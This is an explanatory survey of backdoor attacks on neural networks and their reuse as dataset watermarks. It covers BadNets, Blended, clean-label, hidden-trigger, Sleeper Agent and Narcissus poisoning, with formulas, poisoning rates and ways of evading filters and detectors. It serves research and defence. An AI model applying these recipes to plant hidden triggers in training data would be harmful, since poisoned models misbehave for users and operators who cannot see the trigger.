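# Backdoors in deep learning as attack and as dataset watermark, and the trade-off between stealth and coverage

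## What is a backdoor, and what do stealth and coverage mean?

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the network give a chosen or abnormal output when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. People usually plant one by altering a few of the network's training examples. Attackers do this to control a model's output when they choose, while dataset owners do it to watermark their data. If someone else's model reacts to the trigger, it was probably trained on the watermarked dataset.

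*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the attack with a photograph of a stop sign. The model classifies the photograph correctly, but when a yellow square is added to the bottom left corner, it classifies the sign as "speed limit". An attacker could cause the same error in a self-driving car by putting a sticker on a real sign.

### Classifiers and the CIFAR-10 example

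Most backdoor attacks target computer vision, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The target is typically a classifier, a function that takes an input such as a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them using a set of examples, the training set, in which each input is paired with a label that names its class.

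A loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. The usual loss for images, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the average loss. Backdoors exploit the fact that training does not check whether a label is true, so fitting a false label lowers the loss just as far as fitting a correct one.

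CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset for such experiments, and its round numbers make arithmetic easy. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, exactly 5,000 per class, and the test set has 10,000.

Suppose someone wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to label any image with a small white square in the corner as "airplane". The square is the trigger and "airplane" is the target label. To plant the backdoor, they take some training images of other classes, such as frogs and trucks, add the square to each, change the labels to "airplane", and return the images to the training set. The altered images are called poisoned examples, or marked examples when the dataset's owner makes them. BadNets, a 2017 attack, introduced this method.

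The recipe is dirty-label poisoning because it changes the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the planter alters the image but keeps the correct label, so a person who compares the two finds no contradiction. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

The poisoning rate, called the marking rate when a dataset's owner adds the backdoor, is the share of training examples that are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1% means 500 images and a rate of 0.04% means 20. Dunnett and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones instead of by the total. This barely changes a 1% rate, which becomes 1.01%, but a 10% rate becomes 11.1%.

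Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. When the backdoor is an owner's mark, this share is called the mark success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate over the whole test set, whereas *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out images that already belong to the target class. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images are airplanes, so if airplane is the target class, a good classifier with no backdoor would score nearly 10% on the first definition.

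Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without poisoned examples. Without poisoning, mean clean accuracy was 94.4%. With a BadNets patch on 20 randomly chosen images, clean accuracy was 94.3% and the attack success rate was 81.2%. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy on ordinary images would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Altering the data or controlling the training

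When a planter can only alter the data, somebody else chooses the network's architecture, the length of training and every other setting. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, distinguishes this situation, data poisoning, from attacks in which the planter also controls the training process. Dunnett and colleagues call the stronger position outsourced training because it arises when a company pays a cloud service to train its model. Downloaded models carry a similar risk, and Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used model weights from third parties.

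A planter who controls training, and not just the data, can also develop the trigger and the model together, for example, or edit the finished parameters. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that flip a single bit in a deployed model's memory. Federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model, falls between these two levels of control, because a malicious participant controls its own data and model updates but not anyone else's.

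A dataset owner can insert a backdoor only by poisoning the data, because whoever downloads the published files does the training. Attackers who can change only the data face many of the same technical limits, so results about one often apply to the other. Results about attacks that require control of the training run have little relevance for owners.

### The attacker and the dataset owner

In the threat model of Yang and colleagues, the attacker can read the clean training set, choose the trigger and the target label, and replace a limited number of examples. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture or training settings. After the data is poisoned, somebody must still put the trigger on an input to activate the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

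The dataset owner's position superficially resembles the attacker's. *CBW* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the owner fully controls the dataset before release but doesn't know how anyone trains on it afterwards. Later the owner can only query a suspect model and see its answers, which may be informative scores or, in the most restrictive case, a single bit that means "accept" or "reject". Dataset ownership verification means deciding from such evidence, usually queries alone, whether the model was trained on the owner's data.

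| | Attacker | Dataset owner |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Part of the training data; later, the inputs that carry the trigger | The whole dataset until release; later, the test queries |
| Does not know | How the victim will train the model | How the suspect trained the model |
| Wants | The target label on triggered inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere | A response that reveals use of the data, and a dataset that stays useful |
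| Hides from | People who collect the data, or who train, inspect and run the model | People who take the data without permission and may try to erase the mark |

Attackers and dataset owners differ more in their aims than in their methods. An attacker cares about clean accuracy mainly because a drop would raise suspicion, while an owner also wants the data to remain useful to honest users. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) therefore lists low distortion alongside effectiveness and stealth. Low distortion means that models trained on the marked data should perform about as well as models trained on the original data. *HoneyImage* (2025) warns that backdoor marks are sometimes visible and can degrade models for legitimate users.

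An owner must also account for chance reactions to the trigger, because even an independent model, one that never saw the marked dataset, will sometimes give the target label. This doesn't harm an attacker, but it could lead an owner to make a false accusation, so the owner needs an independent model for comparison. However, as Li and colleagues stress, an owner doesn't need a mark success rate near 100%, only a statistically significant gap between the responses to the trigger and those to a fair comparison.

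How well hidden a watermark must be depends on who has the data. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) assumes a developer who follows standard training procedures and is typically unaware of any watermark. This case is easier for the owner, because a developer who suspects a watermark can search for it.

Early work on ownership marks altered a fairly large share of the training data. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) added white squares or black lines to 5% of the training images, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The mark's success rate was above 90% in most cases, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2%. The paper also counts these results as evidence of stealth, but neither figure measures whether anyone would notice the altered images.

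### Three meanings of coverage

The research literature uses "coverage" for three different quantities, and a mark can have plenty of one and very little of another.

Trigger coverage is how much of a single input the trigger changes. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels is a local trigger, covering 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or less than 1%. The Blended attack uses a global trigger, mixing a second picture, such as one of Hello Kitty, into the whole image at a blending ratio that sets how transparent that picture is. A trigger with wide coverage can still be hard to see, because a blend can shift every pixel slightly, while a patch replaces a few pixels completely. The distinction between local and global triggers is not always clear. Dunnett and colleagues classify the IAB attack as local because it typically makes small, localised changes, but they note that its pattern can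 have a global effect on the image.

Data coverage is the share of the final training data that carries the mark. It equals the marking rate only if the developer trains on the marked dataset alone. Mixing in other data dilutes the mark, but this can take a lot of data. *PuzzleMark* (2026), a study of marks for computer code, gives the example of a dataset of 0.41 million samples, where diluting the mark from 1% to 0.1% would take 3.69 million more clean samples. For CIFAR-10 with 500 marked images, the same dilution would take 450,000 more clean images.

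Many data owners contribute a far smaller share of the training data. Wu and Cao (2026), in *SLIM*, consider a person who contributed perhaps five or ten emails to a language model's huge training text collection and who cannot coordinate with the other contributors. Their mark consists of several versions of one passage, each with a reworded opening and a different continuation, and it has no target label. After training on these versions, the model continues that opening in an unusually unstable way. In a collection of 500,000 abstracts of scientific papers, 16 versions, a data coverage of about 0.003%, were enough for detection when the owner could also query the model from before this training. Their successful tests without that comparison used 64 versions.

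Feature coverage is how well the poisoned examples represent the range of inputs on which the trigger should work. Features are the numbers that a network computes to summarise an input, and similar inputs get similar features. Yang and colleagues measure the shortfall in coverage as

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ minₛ ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖²

where *hᵢ* is the feature vector of candidate image *i*, *s* runs over the images chosen for poisoning, and *n* is the number of candidates. In words: take each candidate, find the nearest chosen image, square the distance and average. A small Δ means that most candidates have a poisoned example close by.

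Their method sorts the 45,000 CIFAR-10 images outside the target class into 20 clusters and poisons the image nearest the centre of each. This raised the attack success rate to 98.3%, from 81.2% for 20 random images with the same patch and poisoning rate. When the researchers instead chose images to minimise the greatest distance from any candidate to its nearest poisoned image, the success rate was only about 51%, perhaps because this used up the limited number of poisoned images on unusual examples rather than typical ones.

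Feature coverage is somewhat different in speaker verification, where a system decides whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person. The owner of a voice dataset cannot know who will enrol later, so the triggers must be able to reach any region of the feature space. Li and colleagues found that tying one trigger to all speakers usually failed. The model either did not learn the connection or lost much of its ability to tell people apart, since pulling one sound towards every voice also pulls the voices towards each other. They instead grouped the training speakers by similarity and gave each group its own trigger.

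### Who might notice

Stealth is how hard the mark is to notice in the data, in the trained model or in a test query. One observer may miss a mark that another notices.

A faint blend or a clean label can help hide marked samples from people who look through the images and labels, but data filters, which are programs that search a dataset for odd examples, do not depend on human eyesight. *PuzzleMark* cites one such filter, DeCoMa, that catches nearly all the marked samples of two earlier watermarks for code.

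Filters also differ in what they catch, so a mark can be called stealthy only with respect to a particular filter. Wu and Cao compared text marks on three tests: repeated word sequences, how well the text compresses, and similarity between embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. Random characters passed the repetition and embedding tests but failed the compression test. Invented facts, another kind of mark, passed only the compression test.

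Other inspectors examine the trained model and may have no access to the training data. They try to reconstruct the trigger or look for abnormal behaviour inside the network. The simplest inspection is to check clean accuracy, and Abbasi and colleagues treat a small change in it as a sign of stealth. This is a weak standard, because 20 poisoned images barely changed clean accuracy.

Finally, the operator of a model can monitor its queries. Abbasi and colleagues describe detectors that examine inputs as they arrive, though these cause some delay and false alarms. An attacker has to get triggered inputs past such a detector. An owner testing a suspect model has to do the same, because the model's operator could use the detector to spot the ownership test and refuse to answer.

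### The tension between stealth and coverage

Vassilev and colleagues report that data filters work better when an attacker controls a relatively large share of the training data, and they infer a trade-off between an attack's success and its detectability. *DWBench* (2026), which compares 25 watermarking methods for image datasets, also finds inherent trade-offs. These findings could be read as a single trade-off between stealth and effect.

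The experiments don't fit that picture well. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested a driving policy, a model that learns by imitation, using a red square in the corner of the frame as the trigger for the "gas" action. The researchers poisoned 5% of the frames with that action and varied the square's side from 1 to 96 pixels. The effect levelled off at about 5 by 5 pixels, so larger patches were easier to see but worked no better. Poisoning 20% of the frames gave the same result. However, a subtler patch of random noise gave less control over the policy at the lower poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, a better choice of which 20 images to poison raised attack success by 17 percentage points without adding any poisoned examples.

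A mark must also last. The person who holds the model may attempt a removal attack, which is any step meant to stop the model from showing an implanted backdoor. The backdoor may also be lost in distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to copy the outputs of an existing "teacher". A fainter or rarer mark is harder to find, but it may reach too little of the data or too few inputs to work, or too few later copies of the model to be useful. Experiments must determine how much coverage a planter has to give up for a given gain in stealth, and the answer may differ for each kind of coverage and each audience.

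## How does poisoned training data implant a trigger?

Whoever plants the backdoor adds examples to the training data on which responding to the trigger lowers the loss, so ordinary training teaches the model to respond to it. This is easy when the examples have false labels, but the same trigger usually fails when the labels are correct. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers developed several methods that work with correct labels.

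### Dirty-label poisoning: BadNets and Blended

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first tried dirty-label poisoning on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor.

To write dirty-label poisoning as a formula, let the clean training set consist of *N* examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), each an image and its label. Let *P* be the set of examples that the planter chooses to poison, *T* the function that puts the trigger on an image, and *t* the target label. The poisoned training set is

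D′ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ∉ P} ∪ {(T(xᵢ), t) : i ∈ P}

and the poisoning rate ρ is the size of *P* divided by *N*. Here the poisoned images replace the originals. Gu and colleagues instead added triggered copies, which keeps the clean originals and makes the training set larger.

The experiments covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The network failed to give the planned wrong answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the network answer with the next digit up, so that it read a triggered 3 as a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 99.5%, the same as without poisoning.

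The attack still succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training data, a large share by later standards. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports a success rate above 99% at that level. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the training, and in some cases they had to adjust settings such as the step size, so not all of their results show what altered data can do alone. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a standard training procedure and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

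Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The poisoned network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photographed sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

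Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker much less power. Their attacker could add a few images to the training set of a face-recognition system but knew neither the network nor the rest of the data. In their Blended attack, the trigger function for an image *x* and a fixed picture *k* is

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

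At a blend ratio α of 0.2, each pixel takes a fifth of its value from *k* and the rest from the original image.

In one test, *k* was a pattern of random noise, which is harder to notice than a cartoon at the same ratio. The researchers added 115 poisoned images, blended at α = 0.2, to a training set of about 600,000, a poisoning rate of roughly 0.02%. The attack success rate was 53.7% on test images blended at the same ratio and 97.4% on those blended at 0.5. Clean accuracy was 97.8% with and without the poison. The planter can therefore keep the trigger faint in the training data, where people may look for it, and make it stronger in the test query, as many later attacks do.

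The dataset covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 images each. The 115 poisoned images were only 0.02% of the dataset, but they would make up about a fifth of the images under an average person's name.

### Why the network learns the trigger as a shortcut

Training minimises the average loss over the whole of D′, which is a weighted sum of two parts:

L = (1 − ρ) · L_clean + ρ · L_poisoned

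In the CIFAR-10 example, 500 images of other classes carry a white square and the label "airplane". One of them shows a frog and, apart from the square, looks like the thousands of training images labeled "frog". A network that relies on frog features might give "airplane" a probability of only 0.01 for this image, for a loss of about 4.6. If the network has a similar loss on the other poisoned images and gives the correct label of each clean image a probability of 0.9, the poisoned images account for nearly a third of the total loss, although they are only 1% of the data.

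The network can reduce that loss on all 500 images at once by learning a single rule, "a white square means airplane", instead of memorising the images one at a time. The rule hardly changes accuracy on clean images because they don't contain the square. A rule of this kind is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data from a simple feature unrelated to the label's meaning.

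A simplified model shows how hard training pushes towards the shortcut. Suppose the network's score for "airplane" is a sum of evidence from the natural features of the image, plus a number *v* if the square is present. With cross-entropy loss, a small training step on a poisoned example raises *v* in proportion to

1 − p

where *p* is the probability that the network currently gives to the example's label. For the patched frog, *p* is 0.01 and the push is 0.99, close to the maximum. As *v* grows, *p* rises and the push dies away.

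Gu and colleagues found parts of real networks that specialised in the trigger, although no single number was reserved for it. In their digit network, some of the first layer's filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) responded to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present.

### Why clean-label poisoning is harder

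Suppose the planter puts the white square on real airplanes and keeps their correct labels. Once the network has learned what airplanes look like, it might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 without using the square. The push towards the shortcut is 0.05, about a twentieth of what it was for the frog. The push on each poisoned image is much stronger early in training, before the network can recognise airplanes, but the natural features of airplanes receive the same push from all 5,000 airplanes in the training set, while the square receives it only from the few that carry it.

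Correct labels can also make the trigger less effective. To fit a patched frog labeled "airplane", the network has to learn to give the square more weight than the frog's features, and the attack later relies on that weighting. A patched airplane already matches its label, so the square doesn't have to outweigh anything during training. Even if the network learns a weak link between the square and "airplane", that link may not change its prediction when the square appears on a frog.

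*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of false labels by poisoning 25 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.05% of the training set, with and without them. The BadNets patch had a success rate of 88.1% with false labels and 2.6% with correct ones. For Blended, the rates were 78.0% and 1.4%.

Even a large amount of poisoned data can fail to implant a reliable trigger. Turner and colleagues put a BadNets patch on 1,250 images, a quarter of a class, and kept the labels correct. They repeated this for each of the ten classes, and the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one.

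An attacker may have to use correct labels not only for stealth but also because they may not control the labelling, as *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) points out. Someone who posts images online, for instance, cannot decide how a company that collects them will label them.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, made clean-label poisoning work by covering the whole image with a simple signal and poisoning a large share of the target class. For traffic signs, they used a sine wave that runs across the image:

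v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

This is the amount added to the pixel in row *i* and column *j* of an image with *m* columns. The number *f* is how many times the wave repeats, and Δ is its height on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. With *f* = 6 and Δ = 20, the wave appears as faint, almost invisible vertical stripes.

In an experiment on traffic signs, the attacker added a wave pattern to 20% of the target class, or a little over 1% of all the training images. Accuracy on clean signs stayed above 95% in every class. The network learned the wave, but the attacker often had to make it considerably stronger at test time to change the network's answer. On MNIST, the trigger was a gradual change in brightness from left to right, and the results varied a lot by target. At the strength used in training, poisoning 40% of the 9s gave a 91% success rate, but poisoning 20% of the 4s gave only 23%. Accuracy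 on clean digits stayed above 97% throughout.

Clean-label poisoning has an upper as well as a lower limit on the share of the target class's training images that can carry the trigger. Barni and colleagues explain that the trigger should be enough for the network to choose the target class, but the network must still recognise members of that class without it. If too many of them carry the trigger in training, the network stops learning their natural features. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the network misclassified every clean test image from that class.

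### Label-consistent attacks: weakening the natural features

If the natural features already explain the label, the planter can make them less useful. Turner and colleagues did this by altering each image slightly before they added the trigger. In their more effective method, they searched for the small change that most confused a separate, previously trained classifier:

x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

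Here *y* is the correct label and ε limits the total change. The result still looks like a bird to a person but is hard for a network to classify as one. In the simplified model, this lowers *p* and so restores the push towards the trigger. The other method used a generative network to blend the image partway towards another class.

With 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for half of the target classes. Adding an ordinary patch to correctly labeled images was ineffective with fewer than 300 images. The attack had no apparent effect on accuracy on clean images, which was 87%, or 92% when training included random crops and flips.

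The 75-image result relied on a clearly visible patch and on training without crops and flips. Random crops made a patch in one corner nearly useless, so the researchers copied it to all four. With a fainter version of this trigger, they needed at least 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Using the full-strength patch at test time raised the success rate to almost 100% for every class in which the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time.

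Turner and colleagues also tested the shortcut explanation by measuring the network's loss on the poisoned images throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss was low with the trigger but stayed high without it, so the network was relying on the trigger to fit these images and had not learned to recognise their natural features. This is more direct evidence than a high success rate, which shows only that the backdoor works.

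However, making poisoned images harder to classify doesn't always strengthen the attack. Adding a little random noise strengthened it, but adding a lot weakened it. The researchers suggest that a very noisy image contains little evidence for any class, so the network can fit it with only a weak link to the trigger, and the clear features of a normal test image then outweigh that link. If so, the best poisoned images contain evidence against their own label, as dirty-label ones do.

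### Hidden-trigger attacks: keeping the trigger out of the data

The label-consistent attack still puts a patch on the training images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) removed the patch from those images, so the trigger appears only when the attacker uses it. The attack assumes that the victim downloads a trained network and retrains only its last layer or layers. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn each image into a list of features, *f(x)*, that the attacker can also compute.

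The attacker takes an ordinary image *x* from the target class and a triggered image *s̃* from another class, called the source class. They then look for a poisoned image *z* that solves

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², subject to ‖z − x‖∞ < ε

No pixel may change by more than ε, which was 16 brightness levels in most of the experiments. To a person, *z* looks like a normal member of the target class with the correct label. But the last layer receives only the features, which are close to those of a triggered source image, so for that layer the example is effectively mislabeled, as in dirty-label poisoning.

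In a test with 20 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers added 400 poisoned images, just under 2% of the training data. The attack success rate on the chosen source class was 69.3%, and clean accuracy on that class was 84.3%. In a related two-class test, the attack was weaker when the victim retrained three layers instead of one, which is consistent with the attack depending on fixed features. When Souri and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the attack had no fixed features to imitate, and its average success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 4.1%.

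Sleeper Agent, the attack that Souri and colleagues developed, imitates the effect of training instead. The gradient of the loss describes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and each training step moves the parameters against it. The attacker uses a substitute network to calculate *g_adv*, the gradient that triggered source images with the target label would produce. They then make small changes to correctly labelled images of the target class until those images' own gradient, *g_train*, points in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

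A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

which is zero when the directions match exactly. A training step on the poisoned images then moves the network's parameters much as a step on dirty-label images would, even though the data contains neither a trigger nor a false label.

Gradients change as a network learns, so the attacker periodically retrains the substitute on the poisoned data and adjusts the images again. The attacker also chooses images that initially produce large gradients. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, these two steps raised the success rate from 34% to 85.3%. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% without poison. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the success rate was 44% and clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%.

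Those results are for a substitute with the same architecture as the victim's network. When Souri and colleagues prepared the poison on a single network of a different type, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 30%. Using a mix of substitutes, none with the victim's architecture, raised it to 54%. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a dataset owner, who cannot know what kind of network other people will train.

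### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles the target class

In all of these attacks, the planter begins with an arbitrary trigger and then has to make the network associate it with the target class. Zeng and colleagues instead compute a trigger that already points towards that class. Given a substitute network *f*, they look for one pattern δ that solves

minimise Σ L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

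where the sum runs over images *x* of the target class. Adding δ to a picture of a bird makes the substitute even more certain that it is a bird. The pattern therefore acts as a concentrated version of the features that networks use to recognise birds, and poisoning only has to strengthen a connection that training would partly create anyway.

The attacker needs images from the target class but none from the other classes. They train a substitute model on public images of a similar kind, such as faces of other people, and then briefly on the target class. At test time, they make the trigger three times stronger.

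Zeng and colleagues tested this on three datasets:

- On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images (0.05%) gave a success rate of 97.4%. Clean accuracy was 95.2%, against 95.6% without poison.
- On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 poisoned images (0.05%) gave 85.8%, with clean accuracy of 64.7% against 64.8%.
- On PubFig, a set of celebrity faces, three poisoned images out of 12,454 (0.024%) gave 99.9%, with clean accuracy of 93.3% against 93.6%.

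No other attack in their comparison, including dirty-label BadNets and Blended, exceeded 5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, whose designers intended them for higher poisoning rates, but it shows how much the choice of trigger matters when few images are poisoned.

The same property could lead a dataset owner to falsely accuse someone of training on the data. If the trigger consists of features that networks generally associate with "bird", a model that was never trained on the dataset may also classify images containing the trigger as "bird".

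### Triggers for every class and triggers for one

Some triggers work on inputs from every class, while others work only on source classes the planter chose. In dirty-label poisoning, this depends largely on which images the planter poisons. If frogs, trucks and ships all carry the square and the label "airplane", the square is the only thing they share, so the network learns a rule that applies to all of them. If only stop signs carry it, the training data doesn't determine how the network should treat the square on other signs.

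Clean-label attacks that add the trigger to examples of the target class, such as the sine wave, the label-consistent attack and Narcissus, don't require the attacker to choose a source class. They can still work better on some classes than on others. Barni and colleagues found that their sine wave made the model misclassify other speed-limit signs as the target, a limit of 50, more easily than other kinds of sign.

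The hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent need a source class because they imitate triggered images from it. When Saha and colleagues tried to make the hidden-trigger attack work from all 19 other classes, its success rate dropped from 69.3% to 30.7%, where chance would give 5%. They attribute the drop to the variety of the source images, which a small number of poisoned images cannot represent in feature space. Whoever plants the backdoor can add poisoned images to cover more of that space or settle for fewer source classes.

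Success rates for the two kinds of trigger aren't directly comparable. Sleeper Agent's 85.3% on CIFAR-10 was measured only on triggered images from the source class, whereas Narcissus's 97.4% was measured on triggered images from all nine non-target classes. A trigger limited to one source class may still suit a dataset owner, who can take all the test queries from that class, but an attacker who wants to disguise objects from any class needs a broader one.

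### The range of trigger designs

The table compares eight designs. The Narcissus row follows Zeng and colleagues' description, and the other rows follow Dunnett and colleagues' classification. A pasted trigger replaces pixels, an added trigger changes their values, and a warped trigger bends the image.

| Trigger design | Coverage | Fixed or input-specific | How it changes the image | Requires control of training |
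|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Local | Fixed | Pasted | No |
| Blended | Global | Fixed | Added | No |
| Sinusoidal signal | Global | Fixed | Added | No |
| Narcissus | Global | Fixed | Added | No |
| SSBA (sample-specific) | Global | Input-specific | Added | No |
| IAB (input-aware) | Local | Input-specific | Pasted | **Yes** |
| LIRA | Global | Input-specific | Added | **Yes** |
| WaNet | Global | Input-specific | Warped | **Yes** |

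Input-specific triggers became popular because defenders had learned to reconstruct fixed ones. SSBA and LIRA produce a different, barely perceptible pattern for each image. IAB's patterns are more like BadNets patches, but each is made to work only on the image it was generated for. WaNet shifts parts of the picture slightly, so the change depends on the pixels already there.

Of the four input-specific designs, only SSBA is open to a dataset owner, because the other three require control of training.

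The survey by Abbasi and colleagues shows that by 2025 the range of triggers had expanded beyond patches, blends and warps. It now included triggers with a natural meaning, such as a pair of glasses, and others that pass for ordinary photographic effects, such as reflections in a window. Attackers also target tasks other than classification. In object detection, for example, a sticker can make the detector miss an object. Such physical triggers can be very effective, but their success depends on where the object is placed, the camera's viewpoint and the image quality.

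## How few and how faint can the poisoned examples be?

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to notice by poisoning fewer examples or by using a fainter trigger. Either change tends to weaken the backdoor, so an attacker who poisons fewer examples may need a stronger trigger, and vice versa.

### How trigger strength trades against the poisoning rate

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated this trade-off exactly for a model small enough to solve on paper. Their data consists of two equally large classes of points, each scattered around its average in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves each of those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. Because the poisoned points all come from one class, π = 1% means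 that 0.5% of the whole training set is poisoned.

For any π, there is a smallest α that reaches a chosen attack success rate. Seddik and Seddik call the curve of this smallest α against π the attacker's budget curve.

The model is a single artificial neuron, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The second is the square of how far the input lies along a direction *u*, so it is small for ordinary inputs and grows quickly for those far along *u*. When β is fixed at zero, the neuron can only reweight the input's coordinates, like a network whose internal features stay frozen during training. If β can vary and *u* matches the trigger, the neuron models a network that has learned a feature for the trigger.

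In the frozen case, the poisoned points tilt the weights *w* by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger then moves a test input a distance α in the tilted direction, which changes its score in proportion to

πα × α = πα²

With feature learning, the poisoned points also switch on the squared term and give it a weight β proportional to πα². The trigger moves the test input a distance α along *u*, squaring turns this into α², and the score changes in proportion to

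πα² × α² = πα⁴

To keep the same success rate as π falls, the attacker has to hold the relevant product constant, so the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) with frozen features but only as π^(−1/4) with learned ones.

To poison 100 times fewer examples, the attacker must make the trigger 100^(1/2) = 10 times stronger if the features are frozen, but only 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times stronger if they are learned. For 10,000 times fewer examples, the trigger must be 100 times stronger with frozen features and 10 times stronger with learned ones, so feature learning helps the attacker more as poisoned examples get rarer.

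In both versions of the neuron, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so it does not reveal the attack. The success rate also has the same upper limit in both, because some inputs are such extreme members of their own class that no trigger can change how the neuron classifies them. For a neuron with 93% clean accuracy, the formula gives a limit of about 98.5% when π is small.

A trigger's effect also depends on how large α is relative to the class's natural variation in the trigger's direction, so a trigger hidden where the data varies a lot has to be stronger. Seddik and Seddik say that a weaker trigger is enough in such a direction, but their formula implies the opposite.

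They checked the two exponents on one pair of classes from each of three image datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they measured the averages and spread of the real images, drew 10,000 artificial points from Gaussians with the same averages and spread, and varied π from 1% to 36%. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2 on all three datasets. Because the training points were artificial, this mostly confirms the mathematics and is weaker evidence about real images.

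Feature learning can make a backdoor much more successful. On purely synthetic data with π = 1% and α = 5, the success rate was 70% with feature learning and 33% without, at the same clean accuracy of 93%. Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network both ways, and a weaker trigger was enough with feature learning at every π they tried.

The one-neuron model leaves out a good deal. The analysis fixes *u* in advance instead of learning it, although in a separate test the learned direction kept between 64% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. It also assumes unlimited data, so its results depend on the share of examples that are poisoned and can't be used to judge whether 20 examples are enough. Finally, it uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time, whereas many attackers train with a faint trigger and then use a stronger one.

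### Patch size, position and colour

Earlier experiments suggested that trigger strength matters more than the poisoning rate. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 10,000 backdoored classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their main trigger was a BadNets-style square whose side was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's, so the largest covered 0.64% of the image. They tried five positions, three colours and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%.

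In one CIFAR-10 test at a poisoning rate of 1%, lengthening the square's side from 6% to 8% of the image's raised the success rate from about 40% to more than 90%. With large squares, the poisoning rate hardly mattered. Size thus mattered more than the poisoning rate, and the one-neuron model gives the same ordering because π enters the product once while α enters it two or four times. The driving-policy experiment with red squares showed that size stops helping beyond some point, but most of the patches here were below it.

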